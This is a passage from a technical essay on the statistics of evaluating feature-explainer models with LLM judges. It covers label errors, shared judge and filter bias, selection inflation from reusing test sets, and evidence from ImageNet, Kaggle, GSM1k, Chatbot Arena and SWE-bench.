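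The correction can also magnify noise. If sensitivity and specificity are both 0.6, the correction divides by 0.2, so an error of one percentage point in the observed rate becomes five points in the corrected rate. If the two add up to 1, the judge is as likely to answer YES to a wrong description as to a right one, and no correction is possible.

The error rates must also use the same unit of measurement as the score. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of judges for AI agents that handle transactions, calculated sensitivity from whole patterns but based its score on single conversation turns. It therefore presents its corrected figures only as rough illustrations.

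A simpler adjustment would work for Li and colleagues' five-point scale, which the formula doesn't fit. Suppose a person's scores for a random sample of the outputs average 0.70, while the judge's scores for the same sample average 0.74. If the judge's average over the full test set is 0.76, subtracting the difference of 0.04 gives a corrected average of 0.72. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* describes a refined version of this method that reduces the random error.

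### When the filter and the judge are the same model

Meng and colleagues used Qwen3-30B both to filter the labels and to judge the explanations, so an error it makes in one role may recur in the other.

Suppose Qwen tends to confuse frequency with probability. For features that respond to words like *often* and *rarely*, the filter would accept some wrong "probability" labels along with correct "frequency" labels. An explainer that wrote "probability" for all these features would get a YES every time. A different judge that distinguished the two would at least answer NO wherever the label was "frequency", and a different filter could have removed the wrong labels.

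The training labels also went through Qwen, so the explainer could have learned the confusion from them. Nobody has measured how often this happens with Qwen. Some mistakes will affect only the filter or only the judge, because the filter gets the activating text and the judge gets only the two descriptions. A team could roughly estimate the size of the problem by having a model from a different developer judge the same outputs and having people check the cases where the two models disagree.

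### What a clean split cannot repair

Keeping test labels hidden during development prevents a team from tuning its explainer to them, but it doesn't make the labels more accurate. If a feature that responds to "rather than" is labeled "technical terms", an explainer that describes the feature correctly will lose a point even the first time anyone uses the test set. Adding more test features doesn't help either, because labels from the same source will contain about the same share of mistakes.

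Random mistakes in the labels do less harm than systematic ones. They lower the scores of good explainers and narrow the gaps between explainers, but usually leave the better explainer ahead. Systematic mistakes can reverse the order. For example, suppose 100 labels in a test set of 1,000 features name the topic of the passages, although the feature responds to a single word. Explainer A correctly describes 700 of the other 900 features and all of these 100. Explainer B also gets 700 of the 900 right, but has learned from its training labels to name the topic, and does so for all 100. B then scores 800 and A scores 700, although A is right about 100 more features.

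| Explainer | Correct descriptions | Matches with the labels |
|---|---|---|
| A | 800 | 700 |
| B | 700 | 800 |

B wins by 100 features even if the split is clean and the judge never makes a mistake. To find the error, the team would have to test the features themselves, for example by running the model on passages about the topic that don't contain the word, and on passages that contain the word but are about something else.

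## Why does a test set lose value each time it guides a choice?

A team that keeps the explainer with the highest test score is partly selecting for luck, even when every label is right and the judge makes no mistakes. The resulting error is usually modest if the team chose a few explainers to compare before testing, but it can grow much larger if the team uses each score to develop the next explainer.

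### One frozen explainer

Suppose a team freezes an explainer and draws $n$ test features at random. Let $X_i$ be 1 if the judge answers YES for the $i$-th feature and 0 if it answers NO. The test score is the average

$$S=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}X_i .$$

The team wants to know the explainer's true score $p$, which is the share of YES answers it would get over all the features from which the team drew the sample. A randomly drawn feature has a probability $p$ of being one that earns a YES. Each $X_i$ therefore has an expected value of $p$, and so does the average $S$. In other words, the test score is unbiased. It may be too high or too low on a given sample, but the errors cancel out over all the samples the team might have drawn. Their typical size, the standard error, is

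$$\sigma=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} .$$

The standard error of the 56.1% score that Meng and colleagues report on 1,000 features is 1.6 percentage points. For an explainer with a true score of 50%, the standard error is 3.5 points on 200 features, 1.6 on 1,000 and 1.3 on 1,550.

In this argument, only the claim that each feature has a probability $p$ of earning a YES depends on how the team behaved. The claim holds if the team would have ended up with the same explainer whichever test features it had drawn. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) states this condition for a classifier, which must be "chosen absent any contact with the test set". The team can draw the test features before or after training, as long as nothing about them influences the explainer.

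Now suppose the team has two explainers, A and B, each with a true score of 50%. On 1,000 test features, A scores 48.9% and B scores 51.2%, so the team keeps B. On a different sample, A might have scored higher, and the team would have kept A. Because the team reports whichever explainer happens to score higher on the test features, that explainer's chance of a YES on each of those features is higher than 50%.

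A test set that has guided one team's choices still gives an unbiased score for another team's explainer if the second team has never seen or heard of any result on these features.

### Picking the best of several

The size of the bias is easy to work out for $k$ candidates that all have the same true score $p$. With a few hundred features or more, each test score closely follows a bell curve around $p$. It can be written as $S_j=p+\sigma Z_j$, where $Z_j$ is a draw from the standard normal distribution. If the candidates' errors are independent, the expected value of the highest score is

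$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_j S_j\big]=p+\sigma m_k,\qquad m_k=\mathbb{E}\big[\max(Z_1,\dots,Z_k)\big].$$

The winner's true score is still $p$, so the selection inflation is $\sigma m_k$. The factor $m_k$ is 0.56 for two candidates, 1.16 for five, 1.87 for 20 and 2.51 for 100. For $p=0.5$ this gives the following inflation, in percentage points:

| Candidates | 200 features | 1,000 features | 1,550 features |
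|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| 5 | 4.1 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| 20 | 6.6 | 3.0 | 2.4 |
| 100 | 8.9 | 4.0 | 3.2 |

Each extra candidate adds less inflation than the one before. On a test set of 1,000 features, going from 20 candidates to 100 adds only about one point. The size of the test set matters more, since 20 candidates produce more than twice as much inflation on 200 features as on 1,000.

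The inflation is smaller when the candidates differ in quality, because the winner may not be the luckiest candidate. If one explainer is 15 points better than the rest, it will win on almost any sample and its score will be nearly unbiased.

Real candidates are rarely independent either. Two checkpoints from the same training run find mostly the same features easy, so a lucky sample raises both scores. If every pair of scores has correlation $\rho$, each score splits into a part that all the candidates share and a part of its own:

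$$S_j=p+\sigma\left(\sqrt{\rho}\,C+\sqrt{1-\rho}\,Z_j\right).$$

The shared luck $C$ raises or lowers all the candidates equally, so it doesn't affect which one wins, and it averages out to zero. Only the second part adds to the inflation, which becomes $\sigma m_k\sqrt{1-\rho}$. When two explainers both score about 50%, their correlation is $2a-1$, where $a$ is the share of features on which they get the same verdict. If their verdicts match on 90% of features, then $\rho=0.8$ and the inflation is 45% of what it would be if the scores were independent. For 20 candidates on 1,000 features, the inflation is 1.3 points instead of 3.0.

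The same arithmetic applies to the injection strengths that Meng and colleagues compared. The five versions with strengths of 0.1 or more scored between 53.4% and 56.1% on Global Gold, a spread of 2.7 points. If all five were equally good, the best and worst scores would differ by about 3.7 points with independent errors, and by about 2.6 points if $\rho$ were 0.5. The scores are therefore no evidence that a strength of 0.2 is better than 0.6 or 1.0.

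### A guarantee for candidates fixed in advance

Selection inflation is an average, and an unlucky team may do worse. For an upper limit that holds with high probability, Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, start from Hoeffding's inequality. For one explainer fixed before the draw, it limits the chance that the test score misses the true score by more than $\varepsilon$:

$$\Pr\big(|S-p|>\varepsilon\big)\le 2e^{-2\varepsilon^2 n}.$$

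With $k$ such explainers, the chance that at least one score misses by that much is at most $k$ times as large. Setting $2k\,e^{-2\varepsilon^2 n}$ equal to a tolerated failure probability $\delta$ and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives

$$\varepsilon=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2k/\delta)}{2n}} .$$

With 1,000 features and $\delta=0.05$, the limit is 4.3 points for a single explainer and 5.8 points for 20. The 5.8-point limit covers all 20 at once, so it also covers whichever one scores highest, however correlated the candidates are.

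*Quantitative Overfitting Management for Human-in-the-loop ML Application Development with ease.ml/meter* (Hubis, Wu and Zhang, 2019) uses the same formula to calculate how large a test set must be. To keep every score within 3 points of the truth with 95% confidence, a team needs about 2,050 features for one explainer, 3,700 for 20 and 5,900 for 1,000. Testing a thousand explainers therefore takes less than three times as many features as testing one, provided the team chooses them all before seeing any scores.

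Blum and Hardt also prove that, in the worst case, any method of computing scores from the test set has an error of at least order $\sqrt{\ln k/n}$, so a better way of averaging wouldn't remove the error that comes from comparing many candidates.

### Five checkpoints and a gain of 3.5 points

Meng and colleagues used the same 200 Low-Index Gold features to choose the 1-billion-parameter model's linear map from five checkpoints and then to report a gain of 3.5 points (39.0% against 35.5%). At a score of 39%, the standard error on 200 features is 3.4 points. If the five checkpoints were equally good and their errors independent, picking the best would inflate the score by 1.16 × 3.4, or about 4 points, which is more than the whole gain. But the checkpoints are snapshots of one linear map taken 1,000 steps apart, so their errors are surely far from independent. If the errors had a correlation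 of $\rho=0.8$, the inflation would be 1.8 points, and roughly half the gain might be real. The inflation would be lower still if the earliest checkpoints were clearly worse than the later ones.

Even without selection, 200 features are too few to reliably detect a difference of this size. The standard error of the difference would be 4.8 points if the two explainers' verdicts were uncorrelated, and about 3.4 points if their correlation were 0.5.

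The choice of checkpoint did not inflate the Global Gold result (17.4% against 14.7%), but the result still has sampling error. The gain of 2.7 points is about 1.6 standard errors if the two systems' verdicts are uncorrelated and 2.3 if their correlation is 0.5. This is moderate evidence that the map helps on features of this kind, but each system was trained once, and the gain on Global Train-Standard was only 0.6 points.

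### When one score shapes the next explainer

In the examples so far, the team had all its candidates ready before it looked at the test set. Usually, though, a team scores one explainer, uses the result to build another, and scores that on the same features. This is adaptive reuse, and the guarantee for fixed candidates doesn't cover it.

The reason lies in what $k$ has to count. On 1,000 features a YES-or-NO score has 1,001 possible values. After the first score, the team might build any of up to 1,001 different second explainers, depending on what the score was. After the second score there are up to 1,001² possible third explainers. By the twentieth, there are up to 1,001¹⁹. The team only ever builds 20 of all these explainers, but the test set helped to decide which 20. To be sure that the last score is accurate, the limit would have to cover every explainer that the team might have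 reached by then. Putting 1,001¹⁹ in place of $k$ gives

$$\varepsilon=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)+19\ln 1001}{2n}},$$

which is 26 points for $n=1{,}000$ and $\delta=0.05$, compared with 5.8 points for 20 explainers fixed in advance. The number of rounds now appears directly under the square root, where previously only its logarithm did.

This way of counting comes from *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015), which shows that if $b$ bits are enough to write down everything an analyst has learned from the data, the chance of a misleading result on the next step grows by a factor of at most $2^b$. A score with 1,001 possible values takes about 10 bits. The 26 points are a pessimistic upper limit, because hardly any team would build a different explainer after a score of 51.3% than after 51.2%.

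In ordinary statistics, it also matters which paths a team could have taken but didn't. Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) explains that standard significance levels don't account for the many analyses a researcher could have run or left out. The statisticians Gelman and Loken call this the "garden of the forking paths".

### Scoring 64% with random answers

A 26-point limit doesn't prove that large errors actually occur. Blum and Hardt describe a simple procedure that produces them.

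Suppose each test item is a yes-or-no question about a feature, such as whether it responds to a single word. Someone who knows nothing about the features fills in 200 answer sheets by flipping coins and learns the total score of each sheet, but never the correct answers. If a sheet scores below 50%, they reverse all its answers. They then take the majority vote of the 200 sheets as their final answer to each question.

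Here is a miniature version with three sheets and five features, with answers picked to show the effect clearly:

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 | Feature 5 | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | yes | no | yes | yes | no | |
| Sheet A | yes | no | yes | no | yes | 3 of 5 |
| Sheet B | no | no | yes | no | yes | 2 of 5 |
| Sheet B, reversed | yes | yes | no | yes | no | 3 of 5 |
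| Sheet C | no | no | yes | yes | yes | 3 of 5 |
| Majority of A, reversed B and C | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | 4 of 5 |

Each sheet in the vote is right about 60% of the features, but mostly different ones, so the vote gets 80% right.

With $n$ features, a random sheet's score misses 50% by $0.8\times 1/(2\sqrt n)$ on average, since the average size of a standard normal draw is about 0.8. For 1,000 features that is 1.3 points, so after the reversals the sheets score about 51.3% on average. Now count each correct vote on a feature as +1 and each wrong vote as −1. A single vote has an average of $0.8/\sqrt n$ and a standard deviation of almost exactly 1. The sum of $k$ votes therefore has an average of $0.8k/\sqrt n$ and a standard deviation of $\sqrt k$. The majority is right whenever the sum is positive, so the expected test score is about

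$$\Phi\!\left(0.8\sqrt{\frac{k}{n}}\right),$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal draw is below $x$. On 1,000 features, this comes to 54% with 20 sheets, 64% with 200 and 79% with 1,000. The true score stays at 50% throughout, because on any feature outside the test set the majority of 200 coin flips is just another coin flip.

The first 200 sheets don't depend on any scores, so the guarantee for fixed candidates applies to them. With 95% confidence, none of them scores above 56.7%. Only the combined sheet depends on earlier results, and it scores 64%. If $k$ were just the number of tests, adding a 201st sheet would hardly change the limit.

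*Optimal multiclass overfitting by sequence reconstruction from Hamming queries* (Acharya and Suresh, 2019) shows that this isn't limited to majority votes. Someone who prepares all the answer sheets in advance and uses the scores only in a single final step can inflate the final score as much, up to logarithmic factors, as someone who designs every sheet in light of all earlier scores.

Blum and Hardt's own version throws away the sheets that score below 50% instead of reversing them, so it uses only about half of the sheets and would reach about 60% in the example. In a test with random labels, they used 4,000 labels to compute the scores and held back another 8,000. The combined answers scored well above chance on the 4,000 but no better than chance on the 8,000. Rounding the scores wouldn't help much, because their proof still works if each reported score is wrong by up to $1/\sqrt n$,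 which is 3.2 points for 1,000 features.

### Choosing between two labels per feature

An explainer writes free text, so each feature has far more than two possible answers, which makes scores harder to inflate. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019), in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, studied tests of $n$ items with $m$ equally likely labels per item. They found that, as long as the number of test scores $k$ is below about $n/m$, producing the same inflation as with two labels takes at least on the order of $m$ times as many scores. Acharya and Suresh later showed that this estimate is right up to logarithmic factors.

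However, this protection depends on how many labels are still plausible, and a good explainer will usually have narrowed them down. For feature 14,949, the remaining candidates might be "forever" and "lasting states", but "jazz musicians" won't be among them. Feldman and colleagues suggest treating $n$ as the number of hard items and $m$ as the number of candidate labels left for each.

They tried this on ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark with 50,000 test images and 1,000 categories, starting from a model that classified 75.1% of the images correctly. Using the model's probabilities to guide random guesses, they raised the test score by only 0.42 points after 5,200 scored attempts. When they changed only the 10,000 answers about which the model was least confident, the gain was 1.44 points. When they also limited each of those answers to the two categories the model rated most probable,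 the gain reached 3.0 points, but none of these changes made the model better at recognising new images.

We can do a similar calculation for an explainer, using invented numbers. Suppose a test set has 1,000 features, and the explainer has a firm answer for 600 of them, of which 360 are right. For each of the other 400, it has two candidate descriptions, one of which would get a YES, and it picks between them at random. Its expected score is (360 + 200) / 1,000, or 56%.

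The team runs it 200 times with different random seeds and records the test score of each run. For each of the 400 uncertain features, the team then takes a vote across the runs to choose the description, counting a run with a below-average score as a vote for the other candidate. The firm answers are the same in every run, so they add no noise and the formula applies with $n=400$. The vote gives the right description for about 71% of the uncertain features (285). The test score rises to 64.5%, though the true score is still 56%.

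The team did not need to read any test labels. Combining the best-scoring runs might even look like a sensible way to make the explainer more stable. Feldman and colleagues also give more weight to attempts whose scores are further from chance. In the coin-flip example, this weighting would raise the score from 64% to about 67%.

### An experiment in which nothing can be learned

Dwork and colleagues demonstrated the problem using a procedure that looks more like normal data analysis. They generated a training set and a holdout set (their word for a test set), each with 10,000 items. Every item had 10,000 random numerical attributes and a random label of +1 or −1. The attributes had no relation to the label, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%.

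The analyst in the experiment built a classifier in these steps:

1. Compute each attribute's correlation with the label, on the training set and again on the holdout set.
2. Keep only the attributes whose two correlations have the same sign and are both at least one standard deviation from zero.
3. Of these, take the 500 with the largest correlations on the training set.
4. Add up the 500 attributes, after reversing those with a negative correlation, and predict +1 if the sum is positive and −1 if it is negative.
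5. Measure the classifier's accuracy on the holdout set.

Over 100 repetitions, accuracy on the holdout set averaged more than 63%, with a standard deviation of under half a percentage point. On fresh data, the classifier did no better than chance. Accuracy on the training set was also above 63%, so an analyst who compared the two would have seen no warning sign.

This is close to the majority vote, with attributes in place of answer sheets. By chance alone, about 500 of the 10,000 attributes pass the second step. Those that pass have holdout correlations averaging 1.5 standard deviations, compared with 0.8 for the random sheets. Putting 1.5 into the formula, with $k=500$ and $n=10{,}000$, gives 63%, in line with the experiment.

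The analyst's mistake is to use the same holdout set for the second step, confirming patterns found in the training set, and for the final measurement. Confirming the patterns before trusting them would seem prudent to most people. According to Dwork and colleagues, cross-validation, which repeats the split in different ways, doesn't solve the problem if the analyst uses the same data both to confirm the attributes and to test the final classifier. In their experiment, a holdout procedure that adds noise to its answers prevented the problem.

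A team building an explainer would do the equivalent if it tried many small changes, kept those that improved both the validation and test scores, and then reported the combined system's test score.

### How much of this happens by accident?

People don't develop explainers by guessing answers at random. Feldman and colleagues point out that the more effective attacks take some sophistication, so a well-intentioned practitioner is less likely to carry one out by accident. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* also found little sign of substantial overfitting in more than one hundred real competitions.

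A careless team can still inflate its score to some extent. Nakkiran and Błasiok (2018), in *The Generic Holdout*, describe a scientist who tests many traits one at a time for a correlation with some outcome, in data where the traits and outcome are all unrelated to one another. With 1,000 people and 250 traits, a typical correlation is about 0.025, too weak to report. The scientist then adds up all the traits, flipping the sign of those that correlated negatively. The combined score correlates at about 0.4 with the outcome, which looks like a discovery. Nakkiran and Błasiok think an honest scientist could make this mistake.

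Improving an explainer bit by bit can go wrong in the same way. Suppose a team tries 20 changes to its prompt and training data in turn, and keeps each one that raises the score on 1,000 test features. None of the changes actually makes the explainer better or worse. Each change flips the verdict on 50 features, and each flip is equally likely to raise or lower the score, so a change typically moves the score by about 0.7 points. Adopting only the best of the 20 changes would inflate the score by about 1.3 points. Keeping every apparent improvement inflates it by about 5.6 points, assuming the gains add up, which could easily be enough to support a paper's main claim.

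The inflation depends heavily on how readily the team accepts a change. If it keeps only changes that raise the score by at least 2 points, a change will rarely pass by luck, and the expected inflation over all 20 attempts falls to about 0.1 points. Blum and Hardt offer this as one explanation of why repeated use of a test set sometimes does little harm. An analyst who only checks whether the latest version is well above the previous best learns very little about the test set. But a strict threshold also rejects real improvements of one point, which may be most of what a team finds once its explainer works reasonably well.

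These estimates all assume that the team sees only total scores. If it also reads the verdicts on individual features, it learns 1,000 yes-or-no facts from one test instead of a single number. With two candidate descriptions for every feature, it could swap the description wherever the judge answered NO and raise its score from 50% to 100% in one step, without doing any better on new features. A team is unlikely to patch its explainer one feature at a time, but adding punctuation features to the training set because the explainer missed them in the test is a milder form of the same thing.

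## Has repeated use of test sets done measurable harm?

Repeated use of test sets has done little measurable harm in the cases researchers have examined most closely. For almost ten years, image recognition researchers tuned their models against the same test images in two benchmarks, ImageNet and the smaller CIFAR-10. If the worst case in the theory were typical, much of their reported progress would have been luck. Two large studies in 2019 looked for this harm and found hardly any, which is the best argument against a strict rule that teams may use a test set only once.

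### New test sets for old benchmarks

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new test sets of 2,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet. They took the images from the same sources as the originals and closely followed the original labelling instructions. They then tested models from about a decade of research. Every score fell, by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet, but the order of the models barely changed:

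| Model | Benchmark | Original score | New score | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAugment PyramidNet | CIFAR-10 | 98.4% | 95.5% | 1 | 1 |
| Wide ResNet | CIFAR-10 | 95.9% | 89.7% | 16 | 14 |
| PNASNet | ImageNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet | ImageNet | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | ImageNet | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| AlexNet | ImageNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

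Let $S$ be a model's score on a test set and $p$ its true score on all the images that the same procedure could have produced. The drop then splits into three parts:

$$S_{\text{old}}-S_{\text{new}}=(S_{\text{old}}-p_{\text{old}})+(p_{\text{old}}-p_{\text{new}})+(p_{\text{new}}-S_{\text{new}}).$$

The first part contains any inflation from reuse, the second is the difference in difficulty, and the third is sampling error on the new set. With 10,000 new images, sampling error is unlikely to exceed one point. A single model's scores can't separate the other two parts, so Recht and colleagues compared models. The later models' lead over earlier ones grew on the new images, though it should have shrunk if their higher scores came from tuning on the original test images. Each extra point on the original test set went with 1.11 extra points on the new ImageNet set and 1.69 on the new CIFAR-10 set.

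Recht and colleagues therefore think that the new images were slightly harder. To test how much the choice of images matters, they drew three ImageNet test sets from one pool of correctly labelled photos, varying how many crowd workers had agreed that each photo showed its category. Compared with the original test set, average accuracy was 11.8 points lower on one, 3.2 lower on another and 2.1 higher on the third. The selection rule alone could move scores by about 14 points, more than enough to account for the drop.

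Despite these results, reuse could have inflated all the scores by a similar amount, as Recht and colleagues acknowledge. It could also have slightly inflated the later models' scores without being noticed, because a harder test can widen the lead of strong models and so hide the inflation.

### 120 competitions with a hidden second test

The competition platform Kaggle allows a cleaner comparison because it randomly splits each competition's test items into a public part and a private part. Contestants submit predictions for all the items without knowing which part each belongs to. They see only their public score until the deadline, and the private score decides who wins. A random split makes the two parts equally difficult on average, so a public score that is consistently higher than the private one suggests that reuse inflated it.

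*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* covers 120 competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each. It looks most closely at four scored by accuracy, the largest of which drew 35,247 submissions. Even among the top tenth of submissions, public and private scores differed noticeably in only two of the four, by about one point. In one of those two, the private scores were higher. The best submissions deviated from what chance would produce more often than contestants' first attempts did, so there may have been some overfitting. But with test sets this large, even a statistically significant gap can be too small to matter.

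Larger gaps appeared in five of the 34 accuracy competitions. One had a split that wasn't properly random, and another had about 4,000 brain recordings from only seven people. The other three had a public or private part with between 90 and 209 items. The study treats all five as outliers and doesn't count them as evidence of overfitting. That is reasonable for its purpose, but an explainer's test set of 200 features resembles these outliers more than the competitions with smaller gaps. The study tentatively suggests a minimum of 10,000 test items. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) gives the same figure as the usual minimum in machine learning, and reports little cause for concern at that size if researchers design all their models before testing any.

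Kaggle's contestants also had a good reason not to overfit, because they knew a hidden test would decide the prize. A research team that publishes the same test score it used during development has no hidden test to discourage overfitting.

The evidence from smaller-scale tuning is more mixed. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) looked for cases in which tuning a model's settings improved its validation score but made it worse on a separate test set. This happened in about 40% of the tuning runs.

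### Models that make the same mistakes

Several explanations for the good results could be true at once. Researchers may mostly ignore small gains, and a test with many possible answers is harder to exploit. Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) add in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* that competing models tend to succeed and fail on the same items. The paper defines the similarity of two models as the share of items on which both are right or both are wrong.

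Here is an invented example with two explainers, A and B, and a test set of 1,000 features:

| | B gets YES | B gets NO |
|---|---|---|
| A gets YES | 480 | 80 |
| A gets NO | 60 | 380 |

Explainer A scores 56% on 1,000 features and explainer B scores 54%. Both are right on 480 features and both are wrong on 380, so their similarity is (480 + 380) / 1,000, or 0.86. If their mistakes were unrelated, it would be about 0.56 × 0.54 + 0.44 × 0.46, or 0.50. Only the 140 features on which the verdicts differ affect which explainer scores higher, so chance has less effect on the comparison than it would if all 1,000 did.

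Mania and colleagues calculated the similarity of all 2,145 pairs of 66 ImageNet models. The average was 85%, compared with 62% if the models had made mistakes independently. This comparison is necessary because accurate models often agree even when their mistakes are independent. All 66 models were right on 27.8% of the images and all were wrong on 4.7%. In an automated search for CIFAR-10 models, 20 randomly chosen candidates had an average similarity of 97.5%. Their average accuracy was 96.8%, so independent mistakes would have produced a similarity of about 93.8%.

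Under the standard guarantee, 257,397 models fixed in advance can be tested on ImageNet's 50,000 test images with 95% confidence that every score is within one percentage point of the truth. Taking similarity between models into account raises that number about fourfold. If we also assume that some images are easy for every model and that mistakes on the rest are independent, the number rises to around 100 million.

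Most of this protection, though, comes from the test set's size of 50,000 images. On 1,000 items, a single model's score would differ from its true accuracy by more than one percentage point nearly half the time at the same accuracy level, however similar the model was to others. A similarity of 0.85 between models at ImageNet's accuracy levels reduces selection inflation by only about a third, according to the formula for correlated candidates.

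### Fresh arithmetic problems

The evidence from language models is less reassuring. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) tested dozens of models on GSM8k, a public benchmark of school word problems from 2021, and on GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems that people wrote for the study in the same style.

The new problems were probably no harder than the old ones. Annotators who tried to pick the new problem out of a group of five succeeded 21.8% of the time, barely above the 20% expected by chance. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.36 new problems and 4.07 old ones. Yet some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new set. That drop is the largest of many, so it is probably partly due to chance, but the Phi and Mistral families did worse on the new problems in almost every version and size. The leading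 models of the time showed little or no drop.

Zhang and colleagues tested for contamination by measuring the probability each model assigned to the old test problems, since models usually assign a higher probability to text they have trained on. Models that assigned the problems a higher probability tended to have larger drops, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. One model with a particularly large drop assigned them a fairly low probability. The Llemma models had trained on a few of the problems but showed almost no drop.

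Contamination therefore explains only part of the drop. Zhang and colleagues suggest that some developers may have collected training data that resembled the benchmark, or picked their final checkpoint by its benchmark score. Only picking a checkpoint this way reuses the test set, and the study cannot measure how much of the drop it caused. Mislabeled items in the old set are an unlikely cause, because they would normally lower the old scores and make the drop look smaller.

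GSM1k is the closest of these cases in size to an explainer's test set, and in that case a public score misled readers about some models, though Phi-2, which lost 6 points, still solved more than half of the new problems.

### Picking the best of 27 variants

Selection is easier to isolate on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reports that a few companies could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best one's rating. Meta tested 27 variants before releasing Llama 4. Several of the paper's authors work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, but they disclose this and ran an informative experiment.

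The same Cohere model, submitted twice under different names, received ratings of 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between the two copies. Each rating had a margin of error of about 20 points, so chance could easily explain the gap. A company that published only the higher rating would have gained 17 points by luck. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, but some of that gap may reflect a real difference in quality.

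The likely size of the effect is in dispute. Singh and colleagues estimated it with a simulation, but their paper reports a gain of about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 in another. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a rebuttal, objects that the simulation just draws numbers from a bell curve, so its result depends entirely on the chosen spread. It reports a different simulation in which 50 identical variants ended up with negligible differences.

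The effect is somewhere in between, by a rough calculation. If the margins of error are the usual 95% ones, the standard error of a rating is about 11 points, and the best of 27 equally good variants would be overrated by about 22 points when selected.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* argues that this bias quickly disappears as people cast new votes on the published model. This is a good point about inflated ratings, because if a variant wins on its first 2,000 votes and then receives 2,000 more, the inflation should fall by about half. Willison, who writes a blog about language models, was more concerned that companies could cherry-pick a variant and quietly withdraw the rest. New votes don't solve that problem, because the company with 27 attempts still has a better chance of finding a variant that voters like.

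Contamination in the strict sense plays little part in the Arena leaderboard because users keep writing new prompts, but companies can train on the prompts they receive through it. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. The model had adapted to the kind of question and answer that the test rewards. Arena prompts have no answer keys that could be wrong, although voters may prefer an appealing answer to an accurate one.

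### Faulty tests in a coding benchmark

In SWE-bench Verified, models try to fix problems in real software, and automated tests check their solutions. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit and said the benchmark had lost its value as a measure of coding ability. As The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, the audit covered 27.6% of the benchmark, 138 problems that models often failed to solve. At least 59.4% of these had tests that rejected correct solutions. The auditors also found that leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems in training.

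The 59.4% figure amounts to about 82 faulty problems out of 500, or 16% of the benchmark. It doesn't apply to the benchmark as a whole, because the auditors picked out problems with many failures.

Both faults would have distorted a model's score the first time anyone ran the benchmark, so reuse didn't cause them. Faulty tests lower scores and contamination raises them, but the errors don't simply cancel out, because a model that has memorised the original fix may pass a test that wrongly rejects every other correct fix. Choosing checkpoints by this score would then favour those that have memorised more fixes.

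### How much of this carries over to explainers?

None of the studies cited so far measured how reusing a test set affects an explainer's score. Any conclusion about explainers therefore depends on how closely the conditions in those studies match the conditions under which explainers are tested.

Explainer test sets differ from ImageNet most clearly in size. Picking the best of 20 equally good, independent candidates inflates the score by 3.0 points on 1,000 features and 6.6 on 200, but would add only about 0.4 on ImageNet's 50,000 images. ImageNet's history is therefore weak evidence that an explainer's test set can withstand repeated use.

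Similarity between candidates probably protects explainers from overfitting to a reused test set more than it protected the ImageNet models. One team's candidates often share a base model, a training set and most of their settings, so they are likely to fail on the same features. A team can check this without new labels by counting how often two candidates get the same verdict. The protection is weaker across teams that use different base models or training labels.

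A noisy judge reduces that protection. If the judge changes its verdict on 10% of the features when it sees the same descriptions again, two identical explainers have a similarity of 0.9. A team that scored one explainer 20 times on 1,000 features and reported the best result would gain about 1.3 points by chance, just as the two copies of Cohere's model received different ratings by chance. Averaging the verdicts from several runs would remove most of this effect.

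Consistent errors by the judge are harder to detect. If the judge scores broad descriptions too highly, for instance, repeated selection will produce an explainer that writes broad descriptions. Its score will stay high on new features as long as the judge stays the same. A good result on a second test set therefore rules out luck with the first set's features, but not overfitting to the judge.

Few teams have used each explainer test set so far, which is an advantage over the standard image benchmarks that thousands of papers have used. But even one team can use a test set repeatedly to choose among versions of its explainer. Meng and colleagues scored 22 versions of their large explainer on the same three sets, though they don't say whether the scores guided any choices. Developers can also read the individual verdicts and labels, while Kaggle's contestants saw only total scores.

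What a team wants to claim also matters. The ImageNet replication supports trusting rankings when models are several points apart, as Li and colleagues' explainer and their lookup method are. It offers less support for close rankings, since the model originally ranked fourth came first on the new images. It gives no support for reading a score as an absolute level of accuracy, because every score fell by more than 10 points on the new images. Someone would need that absolute level to know what share of an explainer's descriptions they can rely on.

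A direct study would be fairly easy. Recht and colleagues say they would have needed a second ImageNet test set drawn at random from the same source as the first, which they didn't have. Meng and colleagues have something close to this for their explainer trained on 12,000 labels. The other 36,000 features in their largest training set come from the same pool as Global Train-Standard, and this explainer has never trained on them. If it scored clearly lower on those 36,000 than on the original 1,000, reuse would be a likely cause. But the original score has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so the comparison could reliably detect only an inflation of several points.

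## How can test features leak into an explainer's training?

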